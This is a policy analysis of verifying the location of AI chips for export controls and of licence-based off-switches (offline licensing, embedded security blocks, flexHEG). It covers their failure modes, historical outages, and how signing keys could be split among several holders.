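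Much of the remaining danger is on the server, outside the chip. The agent that passes messages to the GPU is an ordinary program, and an attacker who takes over the server through it can end every job without touching the GPU's firmware. A faulty update can do similar damage by accident. In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Part of that software ran in the core of the operating system, so it could crash the whole computer even though nobody had designed it as an off-switch. A location agent should be small enough for outsiders to inspect and should run with as few privileges as possible, ideally on a separate machine.

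The agent also needs its own updates, so its maker can fix a bug without replacing the firmware that runs the chip. But an update channel is also a way to send in new instructions, and a far more powerful one than the challenge. Operators should be able to try each update on a few machines and return to the old version if something breaks.

Several landmarks help only if the rule for combining their results is sensible. Suppose three landmarks are close enough to confirm a chip's location, and each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others.

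| Rule for confirming a location | How often landmark outages prevent it | Corrupt landmarks needed to clear a smuggled chip |
|---|---|---|
| Any one landmark | 1 time in a million | One |
| Two of the three | About 3 times in 10,000 | Two |
| All three | About 3 times in 100 | Three |

Requiring two of the three landmarks looks like the best compromise. The figures are too optimistic if the landmarks share software, a cloud provider or an operator.

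A missed check should start a repair period. This period can be fairly long because the chips keep working, although a longer wait leaves the regulator with older leads. One reasonable arrangement would alert the operator after a day and the regulator after two weeks. The alerts would give the date when a landmark last confirmed the chip's location, without making any claim about where it is now. The rules would also need to cap the total number of days per year that a chip can go without answering checks. Otherwise, an operator could report a new fault every two weeks and never answer one.

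Sites that keep their machines off the internet need an offline alternative. CAIS Action Fund points to the bill's provision for audits and company attestations. An inspector could also bring a portable landmark, connect it to the internal network and collect a signed reply from every chip in the building. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a method that could be used between visits, in which systems sold to the same customer regularly confirm that neighbouring systems are still there. This shows that the machines are together but not where they are. A smuggler could pass the check by moving the whole group at once, but the next inspector would find the machines missing.

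### How CSET compares the methods

The September 2026 study from CSET, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judges location methods on four criteria: verifiability (a regulator can check the result), accuracy (the result is close enough to the truth), security (cheating is hard) and repeatability (the check can be repeated later). Only physical inspections and pings met all four. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The last column of this table adds a simple way to cheat each method.

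| Method | Meets all four of CSET's criteria | A simple way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | Bring the chips back for the visit |
| Ping | Yes | Steal the chip's key and answer from a permitted place |
| Mail-in inspection | No | Retrieve the chip, post it to the inspector, then return it to the smuggler |
| Video inspection | No | Film someone else's chips, or fake the footage |
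| Inventory software | No | Enter false records |
| GPS | No | Broadcast false satellite signals |
| Network topology, which infers location from the networks a chip connects to | No | Route the traffic through a permitted country |

A determined cheat can still defeat either of the methods that passed, but in different ways. A stolen key doesn't help an operator who has to show an inspector the chip itself, and an operator who brings chips back for an audit will probably miss pings while the chips are away. This is a good reason to combine the two methods, as CSET recommends. NVIDIA is doing something similar by requiring the software while continuing to verify products at customers' sites after shipment.

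CSET describes the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial". IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million. Landmarks are unlikely to be the expensive part. If each cost $20,000 a year, 500 would cost $10 million a year. Spread over two million chips, that is $5 a year for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Keeping accurate records of where each chip should be, and paying people to investigate the ones that don't respond, could easily cost more.

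Pings also scale better than inspections as the number of chips grows, according to CSET. But whether they are more cost-effective depends on how many smugglers can fake a reply, because a ping can't detect a smuggled chip if the smugglers have stolen its key.

CSET researchers support location verification but think its shortcomings have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. CAIS Action Fund, which favours the technology, puts the figure at about 50 miles. A chip could move from an approved company's building to a barred company's in the same city without changing the result.

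Pings also can't show who is using a chip. When a Chinese company rents computing time in Malaysia, the chips stay at their recorded location. Location checks are therefore mainly useful against smuggling between countries. Feldgoise told Tavenner that even there, nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the added cost and trouble would deter.

CSET recommends a cautious timetable in which each company would first use any method that met the four criteria. After a testing period, the Bureau of Industry and Security could require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose. The trial could also show how often lawful chips miss a check and for how long, which is essential for judging fail-safe designs. Regulators should collect this data before they penalize missed checks.

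CSET would also make a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, however many times the chip changed hands. That entity could be the Bureau, the chip designers or trusted third parties. According to Tavenner's interview, a chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. If each seller had to track its own sales, one dishonest reseller could break the record of where a chip went.

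CSET proposes that a third party certified by the Bureau run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. That makes sense, because the designer has a commercial interest in weak detection and foreign customers distrust the US government. To avoid a single point of failure, the Bureau could keep one register but certify several landmark operators with separate software and networks.

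### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) contrasts that statement with an account from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, who told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said of the idea in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

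The remark alone would be weak evidence, because Foster co-sponsors the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's later actions are much stronger evidence. It is now making its location tool compulsory for many foreign customers. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had developed and deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. These actions make it hard to argue that an ordinary location check is infeasible.

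Supporters had argued for some time that location checks are feasible. CAIS Action Fund points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers he did not expect the required firmware update to take Nvidia much work. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the principles behind the checks simple and predicts that they will become the main way of monitoring chips. GeoComply sells location technology and would benefit from a mandate.

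None of this shows that the check works against people trying to beat it, because customers chose whether to install Nvidia's software and smugglers had no reason to. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), reports on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. It lists protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research.

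CAIS Action Fund complains that trade associations want proof at global scale before any mandate but oppose the deployment that would provide it. The complaint is fair, and CSET's trial period is a sensible solution. The industry's demand for evidence would be more convincing if companies published their own results, such as how often lawful chips fail to respond.

Some critics object to capabilities the proposal doesn't require. A daily reply from each chip would be enough for a regulator looking for exports to China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers within opaque, layered infrastructure. Ruling out a distant country also takes much less precision than finding a precise location, for which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says timing is often unreliable. That objection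 matters more near a border, where a data centre in northern Vietnam, for example, might need a landmark almost next door to rule out China.

Both critics make a stronger argument when they say that a chip's location means little without context. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American cloud company or a Chinese shell company training a model. CSET acknowledges this limitation. Faster pings would not solve this, but a register of intended users and better checks on cloud customers would help.

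### Does the check give attackers a way in?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips used by governments, armed forces and critical infrastructure, or even disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw even after the law changed. Part of this argument concerns off-switches, which the 2025 bill had not ruled out, rather than location checks. The group also expected the mechanism to need extra components and power, which a software ping on existing hardware largely avoids.

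CAIS Action Fund replies that location software would not read customers' data or alter performance, and that it would extend the attestation functions already in modern GPUs without introducing new hardware vulnerabilities. This answers the concern about hardware well, but new software can have vulnerabilities too. For a cloud company that already uses remote attestation, the added risk is probably small. For a laboratory whose servers never contact outsiders, any outside connection is a major change, and the offline alternative is safer. Owners should also be able to remove the agent once the export rules no longer cover their chips, which would eliminate much of the risk from old flaws.

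The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and CAIS Action Fund argue over the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in means of government access. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that the checksum protecting the government's access field was so short that users could guess a valid one, then keep the encryption while locking the government out. The Center wrongly says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. CAIS Action Fund is right that a ping, unlike Clipper, gives nobody a way to read private data. But Clipper is still a useful warning for location checks, because a mandated feature can burden honest users while the people it targets find a way around it.

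With the safeguards above, an attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its results and perhaps look for bugs in the agent. If the agent runs with full privileges on every server, one such bug could let the attacker shut down a data centre. In that case, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's warning holds even though nobody has built an off-switch.

The harder worry for foreign buyers is that a feature that only reports location might later be used to disable chips. O'Gara and colleagues, who see location checks as a way to keep chips available to more countries, suggest that knowing where diverted chips are could make it possible to deactivate them. Foster plans to go further with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect, so a failed check could stop the chip.

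## Can a licence requirement or off-switch fail safely?

Under a licence of the kind Foster proposes, a missed renewal could stop a working chip. Milder versions already exist that restrict some functions but leave the rest of the chip working. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain processor functions, and in 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Three published designs, all co-written by the former Intel firmware engineer James Petrie, could stop the whole chip.

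### Offline licensing

The simplest design needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes offline licensing, which a manufacturer could add through a firmware update. It is "offline" because the chip needs no network connection, so an owner could carry the licence in on a memory stick. It works like this:

1. The chip starts up and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
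2. The firmware checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. The firmware permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance, counted in clock cycles, to a meter.
4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

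Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If the next licence is late, the chip displays an error and blocks all further computation, with no warning stage or slow mode. The main protection is that the chip can store several licences and switch to the next one automatically.

A wrong date does no harm, because the firmware counts clock cycles, not dates. But chips run at slightly different speeds, so those in a cluster would use up their licences at different times, and the first to run out could stop the whole job. Petrie also suggests comparing several counters to catch tampering, and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. A lawfully used chip with one faulty counter would also lose its allowance.

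The memory that prevents reuse could also disable a chip permanently. The chip has to record used serial numbers somewhere that nobody can rewrite. Petrie suggests spare eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow only once, and guesses that tens or hundreds might be available. If a chip has 100 and blows one per licence, each licence must last at least 18 days for the chip to reach five years. However, the chip also loses its unused allowance whenever it loses power, and needs a new licence to start again. If maintenance cuts its power every week, it will run out of fuses in under two years and never work again. Petrie's alternative, requesting fresh authorisation at every start, saves the fuses but means that no chip can restart without the regulator.

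Faulty firmware is also hard to undo. The design relies on rollback protection, which stops a chip from running older firmware, because older firmware might lack the licence check. If a new version wrongly rejects valid licences, the owner can't go back to the last version that worked and has to wait for the manufacturer to sign a corrected one.

### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of locks into the silicon, because someone with a chip in a laboratory might get past a single firmware check. Each lock, called a security block, controls a small, essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

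1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip passes it to the authoriser, usually through the owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed permanently in its circuits, then raises its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

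A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add only about 0.5% to an H100.

Each licence must answer a fresh nonce, so an owner can't reuse old licences or have spares signed in advance for a restart. After a power cut, every chip in the building restarts without a valid licence and needs thousands of new ones before it can do any work. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. That would cover a broken connection while the power stays on, but if a storm cut both power and network, the data centre would have to wait for the courier. The signing service would also be large. Petrie's illustrative figures of 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day imply about 23,000 signatures a second.

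One of Petrie's variants avoids random numbers by making the nonce from the block's identity and a counter. Since these nonces are predictable, an authoriser could sign the next few licences early and let the owner store them. This variant needs write-once memory in every block, about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years, so frequent restarts could again exhaust it.

The blocks count operations, so a wrong date can't stop them, but a fault can. An attacker has to defeat thousands of blocks, while a lawful owner needs every block to work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance that at least one would fail. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop lawful use and expects the usual methods of chip design to control the risk. Grouping the blocks in threes, and letting each part of the chip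 run if two of its three blocks agree, would cut the risk from 1% to about one in 100 million. An attacker would still have to defeat thousands of blocks.

The defences can also cause false trips. Petrie suggests detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance that attackers use to make a circuit skip a check. A fault in a building's power supply might also trigger the detectors and stop every chip there at once.

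### A guard processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, flexHEG, that could enforce detailed rules as well as stop a chip.

1. A small guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and inspects what goes in and out.
2. It applies a set of rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model, and can block work that breaks them.
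3. It accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them.
4. It has to receive an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or it blocks the chip.
5. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. If its sensors detect tampering, it wipes their secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip.

This design handles a late authorisation most gently, because the chip could fall back to a baseline set of rules that nobody can revoke. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a baseline that partly slows the chip, while the overview suggests allowing small clusters or specific workloads that authorities have already approved as safe. But smugglers would also have a permanent right to fall back, and if someone finds a security hole in the baseline, nobody can fix it without the owner's cooperation.

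A wrong clock matters more here because the guarantee processor may use a real-time clock to decide when a licence expires. A clock that jumps forward a year would end every licence it controls. Petrie and Aarne's alternative, a cycle counter, avoids that but lets an owner save up unused time.

A broken guarantee processor cuts off the AI chip behind it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three that vote, so that the chip keeps running if one fails, but warn that buying them from several manufacturers may give a saboteur more chances to compromise one. Even a working guarantee processor could wrongly block a lawful workload. Its owner might then have to choose between revealing confidential work and accepting the stoppage. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small, harmless example that triggers the same error might be enough to prove it.

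An accidental tamper response would be the most harmful failure, because the damage can be permanent. Proposed responses include a burst of high voltage, microscopic fuses throughout the chip, and nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy circuits. A battery keeps the sensors running to catch attackers who unplug the chip first. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version in which losing battery power also triggers the response, so a chip left too long in a warehouse could destroy itself.

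That earlier version requires that nobody be able to trigger the response maliciously at scale, and the 2025 overview keeps the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that no message can set them off. But some of the proposed sensors measure temperature and how fast it changes. A cooling failure would heat thousands of chips at once, and an attacker who took over a building's cooling system might be able to cause one. The sensors would therefore have to tolerate large temperature changes, which would also make it easier for a careful attacker to tamper with a chip without setting them off.

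Destroying a chip in response to tampering makes sense only if the owner might openly seize the chips and no inspector could get in. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for verification, and their development plan starts with that version. For export controls, the enclosure could raise an alarm or, at most, wipe its keys. An accidental trigger would then require an inspection or a return to the manufacturer, but it wouldn't destroy the chip.

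### How rare do false trips need to be?

A false trip on one chip can halt a training run that uses thousands, so each false trip has a larger effect in a larger run. The other chips usually have to wait or restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

Take a run on 100,000 chips where each chip trips falsely once in a million hours, or once in 114 years. Together the chips run 100,000 chip-hours every hour, so the run stops about every 10 hours. To limit false trips to one a year, the rate has to fall to

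1 / (100,000 × 8,760) ≈ 1.1 per billion chip-hours

The last column of the table assumes that each interruption costs an hour of work.

| False trips per chip-hour | How often the run stops | Share of the run lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Every 10 hours | About 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | Every six weeks | About 0.1% |
| 1.1 in a billion | Once a year | About 0.01% |

The reliability target is harder to meet for embedded blocks. With 10,000 in each chip, the cluster has a billion blocks, and if any one of them can stop the run, each must fail no more than once in about 9 trillion hours.

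These figures should be compared with how often chips already fail. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours. That is about 22 interruptions per million chip-hours, so a false-trip rate of one per million chip-hours would add less than 5%. Operators already save checkpoints often and keep spare chips, so they could probably tolerate this if trips were scattered and easy to reverse. The stricter target becomes important as ordinary hardware gets more reliable, or if recovering from a trip takes days of paperwork.

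Permanent trips are much worse. At one trip per million chip-hours, a tamper response that destroys the chip would ruin 876 chips a year in this cluster, worth about $26 million at $30,000 each. If one enclosure surrounded a whole rack of 72 chips, each trip would destroy all 72.

The average rate also doesn't distinguish scattered trips from simultaneous ones. If a central fault stopped all 100,000 chips together once in 114 years, each chip would still trip once in a million hours. The owner would see no interruptions for decades and then lose all the chips at once, and every other owner might lose theirs at the same time. A regulator should therefore set one limit for individual false trips and a separate, much stricter one for faults that stop many chips together.

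No one has measured a false-trip rate for any of the three designs. Petrie and Aarne list "infrequent false positives" as a goal for flexHEG without giving a number. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could cause serious trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips.

### When expiry dates and locks stopped lawful users

On 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software that mobile operators used to connect phones to the internet. In Britain, about 32 million customers of O2 and other brands that use its network lost mobile data for most of a day. SoftBank's customers in Japan lost service for several hours on the same day. Nobody had attacked anything or ordered a shutdown. Spare equipment doesn't help when every unit contains the same expired certificate.

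Mozilla had a similar failure on the night of 3 May 2019. Its Firefox browser accepts only add-ons that Mozilla has signed, and one of the certificates behind those signatures expired. Firefox began to disable almost all add-ons for users worldwide. The signature check was meant to protect users, but in Tor Browser, which is based on Firefox, it disabled the security add-on NoScript and left some users less safe.

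Each copy of Mozilla's browser rechecked its add-ons only about once a day, so the failure spread over many hours. Mozilla used that time to send out an instruction that suspended further checks, then distributed a new certificate through a system meant for running experiments. Some users had turned that system off and had to wait for a full browser update.

Some trains made by the Polish company Newag appear to have been locked deliberately. In 2022, several would not start after an independent workshop serviced them. The workshop hired members of the hacking group Dragon Sector, who reported in December 2023 that the control software could disable a train that had spent at least ten days at the coordinates of certain rival workshops. They found various kinds of locks in more than 20 trains. Newag denied installing them and took the hackers to court.

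The hackers also found a date condition that made one train report a false compressor fault. The software tested the day, month and year separately, so the condition held late in November and December but switched off again each January. Mistakes like that are easy to make in any feature that depends on a date. The location condition resembles a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that chips should deactivate or limit themselves when they move to an unauthorised area. Lawful chip owners would need a list of the forbidden places and an explanation when a chip stops working. The train owners had neither, so they spent months looking for a mechanical fault.

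Many Windows PCs faced a milder form of expiry in June 2026, when the Secure Boot certificates they rely on, which Microsoft issued in 2011, began to expire. According to Microsoft's guidance, PCs without the replacement certificates would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but would miss new protections for the start-up process. PC firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature, so software that Microsoft signed earlier continues to run.

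An off-switch can copy only part of this, because a smuggler would be happy with a chip that merely stopped receiving updates. Only the licence should have a deadline. The chip should ignore expiry dates on every other certificate it uses to check the licence, or one that nobody remembered to renew could stop chips whose licences are still valid.

### What a feature that can stop a chip would need

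Long, overlapping licences are the most important requirement. Suppose each lasts 90 days and the owner can renew it after 60. If renewal fails, the owner and the regulator have 30 days to fix the problem. A smuggler who steals a freshly licensed chip gets at most 90 days of use, about 6% of a four-year working life. That seems a small concession for avoiding something like the O2 outage.

The trade-off is much worse if the purpose is to stop a dangerous training run within hours, which Petrie also has in mind. Long licences would not expire in time, and short ones would expose every lawful owner to every network fault. When the authorities know where the data centre is and can reach it, cutting the power is a better emergency stop. Licences are most useful for chips that the authorities cannot find, where a delay of weeks matters less.

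Expiry dates should also differ between sites, so that a failed renewal server affects a few data centres each day instead of all of them at once. But all the chips within a single cluster should expire together, because separate dates would give one training run many chances to fail.

Before a chip stops, its owner needs a warning and enough time to save work. The chip could alert the operator thirty days before its licence expires, then repeatedly as the date approaches. After expiry it could shut down in stages, first taking no new jobs and then running at half speed for two weeks before stopping. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could also restrict one capability, such as memory transfers, and leave others unrestricted. Slowing a single chip would slow most large training runs, because the other chips wait for the slowest one. The operator should therefore be able to move the job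 off an affected chip before the slowdown begins. Even after a chip stops, its owner should be able to copy out the contents of its memory.

Each stop order should name the chips it covers, and the system should limit how many one order can reach. A chip can't enforce that limit because it can't detect orders sent to other chips. The equipment that signs orders could enforce it, for example by requiring a second approval to stop more than 1,000 chips a day. Using different keys for different batches of chips, as Petrie suggests, would limit the damage from a stolen key. Neither measure helps if the renewal service fails, because no stop order is involved. To cover that case, an independent body could hold a reserve of signed licences and release them when the service has been down for a set time. This would work with offline licensing and with the counter variant of the embedded blocks, but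 not with random nonces.

Most protection against replay concerns old licences, but old stop orders are dangerous too. If a regulator stops a chip by mistake and then restores it, anyone who kept a copy of the order could use it to stop the chip again. Orders therefore need serial numbers and expiry dates, and a restored chip must reject any order issued before it was restored.

Recovery has to work on a chip that has already stopped. The chip must accept a new licence and a corrected firmware update without first needing a valid licence, and the repair must not depend on the server or certificate that failed. Petrie and colleagues' 2024 report left recovery from a bad firmware update as future work. Operators and the regulator should practise recovery each year by letting the licences on a few lawful chips expire and measuring how long it takes to restore the chips. These drills could reveal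 that a backup key doesn't work or that nobody answers the emergency number, while only a few chips are affected.

Critical uses need an exemption, but a chip can't detect whether a hospital is using it. Exempting particular chips by serial number would make them more valuable to smugglers. FlexHEG's baseline is a better option because a small cluster could keep running an approved medical model after its licence lapsed, whoever owned the cluster. The exemption would then cover work that there is less reason to stop through export controls. Until such a baseline exists, critical services should have backup machines without the feature.

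Finally, the requirement should end on a date fixed in advance. Otherwise, someone has to run the licence server for as long as the chips exist, even if the export rules change or the organisation running it closes. With offline licensing, the regulator could issue a final licence with a very large allowance, but the chip would lose it at the next power cut. A simpler method for both licensing designs is to publish the private signing key for that batch of chips. Anyone could then sign licences for them, so the chips would no longer depend on the authoriser. Petrie warns that if an attacker instead destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would be permanently disabled.

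### Is an off-switch a single point of failure?

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls building kill switches and backdoors into chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts features such as remotely wiping a phone because they are optional and the user controls them. It adds that its GPUs are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a false stop could endanger lives. Some of these GPUs are not the data-centre chips that current bills cover, but a flaw in a shared design could affect both.

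The part of this argument about secrecy doesn't apply to a published licence requirement, but the point about concentration does. The designers reply that both the authority and the hardware can be distributed, with several organisations signing each licence and thousands of blocks checking it.

Requiring several signers and many blocks protects well against theft and bypass, but much less against false shutdowns. Several signers make a licence harder to forge, but renewal still stops if too many of them are offline or refuse. Thousands of blocks make the lock harder to defeat, but identical blocks share any design flaw and check signatures against the same key. Petrie suggests mixing several block designs so that a single weakness can't unlock the chip. However, if the chip needs all its blocks to run, a failure in any one design will stop it, so each added design gives the owner another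 possible cause of shutdown. Mixed designs would protect lawful use only if the chip could run when most of them agreed, which would reduce security somewhat.

NVIDIA's position has its own weakness, because its firmware signing keys already concentrate the power to stop its chips. Owners can manage that risk by declining updates, but a licence requirement would take effect if they did nothing, which would leave them unable to manage the risk.

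Castro's objections in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, are more commercial. Castro expects offline licensing to raise costs and make American chips less competitive, and thinks foreign users would fear that Washington could, on its own, shut down their computing clusters. American officials have raised the same fear about Chinese-made cranes at US ports and internet-connected Chinese cars.

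The cost objection is weak for the silicon itself, because 10,000 security blocks would add only about 0.5% to a large chip. Running a reliable renewal service and compensating owners for false stops would probably cost more. The objection about trust is stronger, and better engineering can't fully answer it. A buyer in India or the Gulf would reasonably ask who can refuse to renew the licence. If only the US government can, distributing the hardware changes nothing for that buyer. Sharing the authority would help only if the US government gave up the power to stop the chips by itself, which is what makes an off-switch attractive to it.

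## Who should hold the keys?

Who could switch off an Indian or Gulf buyer's chips depends on who holds a few secret keys and how many people have to agree before anyone can use them.

### What each key can do

| Key | A thief could | A coerced employee could | A lawful order could | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Answer location checks in place of that chip | Certify a fake chip at the factory | Make the vendor withdraw a chip's certificate, so that it fails every check | The chip. The vendor holds the key that certifies it. |
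| Firmware signing | Install software that skips a check or stops the chip | Sign an altered version for one target | Make the vendor write and sign an off-switch | The vendor |
| Licence issuing | Keep smuggled chips running | License a front company or hold up a rival's renewal | Refuse renewals to a whole country | Nobody yet |
| Landmark server | Clear a smuggled chip or place a lawful one in China | Falsify a few results | Make the operator hand over customers' locations | Nvidia, for its own tool |

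A stolen identity key does the least damage because it belongs to only one chip. Theft of the vendor's certifying key would do more, since the thief could certify chips that don't exist and answer location checks for them from Singapore. A thief with the licence key could keep smuggled chips running, but couldn't stop lawful ones unless chips also accepted stop orders signed with that key. Stop orders should therefore be signed with a separate key.

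Good security does not protect a signing key against a lawful order to use it. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel the signature. An order requiring Nvidia to sign firmware that disables chips in one country would raise the same question, and the government would probably cite national security.

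### Hardware modules and split keys

A careful company keeps its signing key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs what authorised users submit but never releases the key. This prevents an intruder from copying the key, but one who takes over the computer that sends requests to the module can still get malicious firmware signed.

Modules also break, so the key needs backups. Petrie recommends encrypted copies in several places, but each complete copy gives thieves another target.

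Secret sharing avoids complete copies. To split a secret *s* so that any three of five holders can recover it, choose two random numbers *a* and *b* and define

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

Holder 1 receives *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate *f*(0), which is the secret. If *s* is 7, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, the first three shares are 10, 15 and 22, and those holders recover the secret by computing 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime number, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

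A split key is still vulnerable because somebody has to reassemble it to use it, and one machine then briefly holds the whole key. A threshold signature removes this step. Each holder uses their share to compute part of a signature, and a computer combines the parts into one ordinary signature. The complete key never has to exist anywhere, even at the start, because the holders can also generate their shares jointly.

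The chip can't distinguish a signature made jointly by several holders, each with part of the key, from one made by a single holder. A vendor could therefore split an existing firmware key without changing the chips already sold. It would have to destroy the old complete copies of the key and persuade outsiders that it had.

### Five holders

Suppose that each of five holders has a 5% chance per year of losing control of its share to an attacker, and a 5% chance of being unavailable when someone needs a signature. If the holders fail independently and any three can sign, the chance that an attacker gets enough shares in a year is

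10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The chance that too few holders are available is the same, because three absences out of five also block a signature.

| Who must sign | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance of being unable to sign |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 5% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% |

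Requiring all five holders to sign makes misuse negligible, but signing fails almost one time in four. For licences, three of five looks about right. A failure to sign stops lawful chips, but overlapping licences give an absent holder weeks to return. Stop orders should need four signatures, because a forged order does immediate harm, while a day's delay in a genuine one seldom matters.

These figures cover one year, and stolen shares accumulate. Over a five-year chip life, each holder has a 23% chance of losing its share. If nobody notices the thefts, the chance that an attacker collects three rises to 8%. The holders can reduce this risk by refreshing their shares every year, which replaces all five without changing the public key in the chips. Old shares then become useless, and the five-year risk falls to about 0.6%.

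The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the five key holders are independent. If they all use the same model of hardware module, and there is a 1% chance per year that someone finds a flaw that lets them open it, the yearly risk of misuse rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. One court with authority over all five holders, or one contractor that maintains their equipment, would raise the risk in the same way.

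Collusion can make a split key less secure than a single one. If two holders answer to the same government, that government needs only one more share to misuse the key. The chance that at least one of the other three holders loses control of its share in a year is 14%, nearly three times the risk for a single independent holder.

With a threshold of three, no more than two holders should share a supplier, an employer or a legal system. Five holders therefore need at least three of each among them.

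The threshold also determines who has a veto. If the US government controls two of the five shares and four signatures are required, it can stop a country's chips on its own by refusing to renew their licences. If three signatures are enough, the other three holders can still renew them. Negotiators would probably argue more about the threshold than about any detail of the cryptography.

### The firmware key can undo the others

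In Petrie's offline licensing design, the firmware checks the licence. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore release a version that doesn't check. If the vendor alone holds the firmware key and has the same 5% chance of compromise, the chance of misuse for the whole system is

1 − (0.95 × 0.9988) ≈ 5.1%

If the vendor had kept both keys under the same protection, the figure would have been 5%. Recruiting five licence holders in several countries would not have lowered that figure. Splitting both keys among independent groups of five would lower it to about 0.2%.

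Petrie's embedded blocks close only part of this gap. The public key is part of each block's circuitry, so new firmware can't make a block accept a forged licence. This protects the regulator from the vendor. The owner is still exposed, because firmware also controls the chip's clock and power, and the vendor could use firmware to stop the chip.

FlexHEG, the design with a guard processor in a sealed box, has a similar problem in its update schedule. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also make the interval between compulsory updates adjustable. Whoever could shorten it from three months to a day would have a fast off-switch, so changing the interval should require as many signatures as a stop order.

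The most direct remedy is joint firmware signing, in which the chip installs an update only if both the vendor and an independent reviewer have approved it. With one reviewer and the same 5% figures, the chance of misuse falls to 0.25%, but the chance of being unable to sign rises to almost 10%, which could delay an urgent security fix. It seems better to authorize three reviewers and require approval from the vendor and any one of them. The chance of misuse is then 0.7%, and signing fails hardly more often than with the vendor alone.

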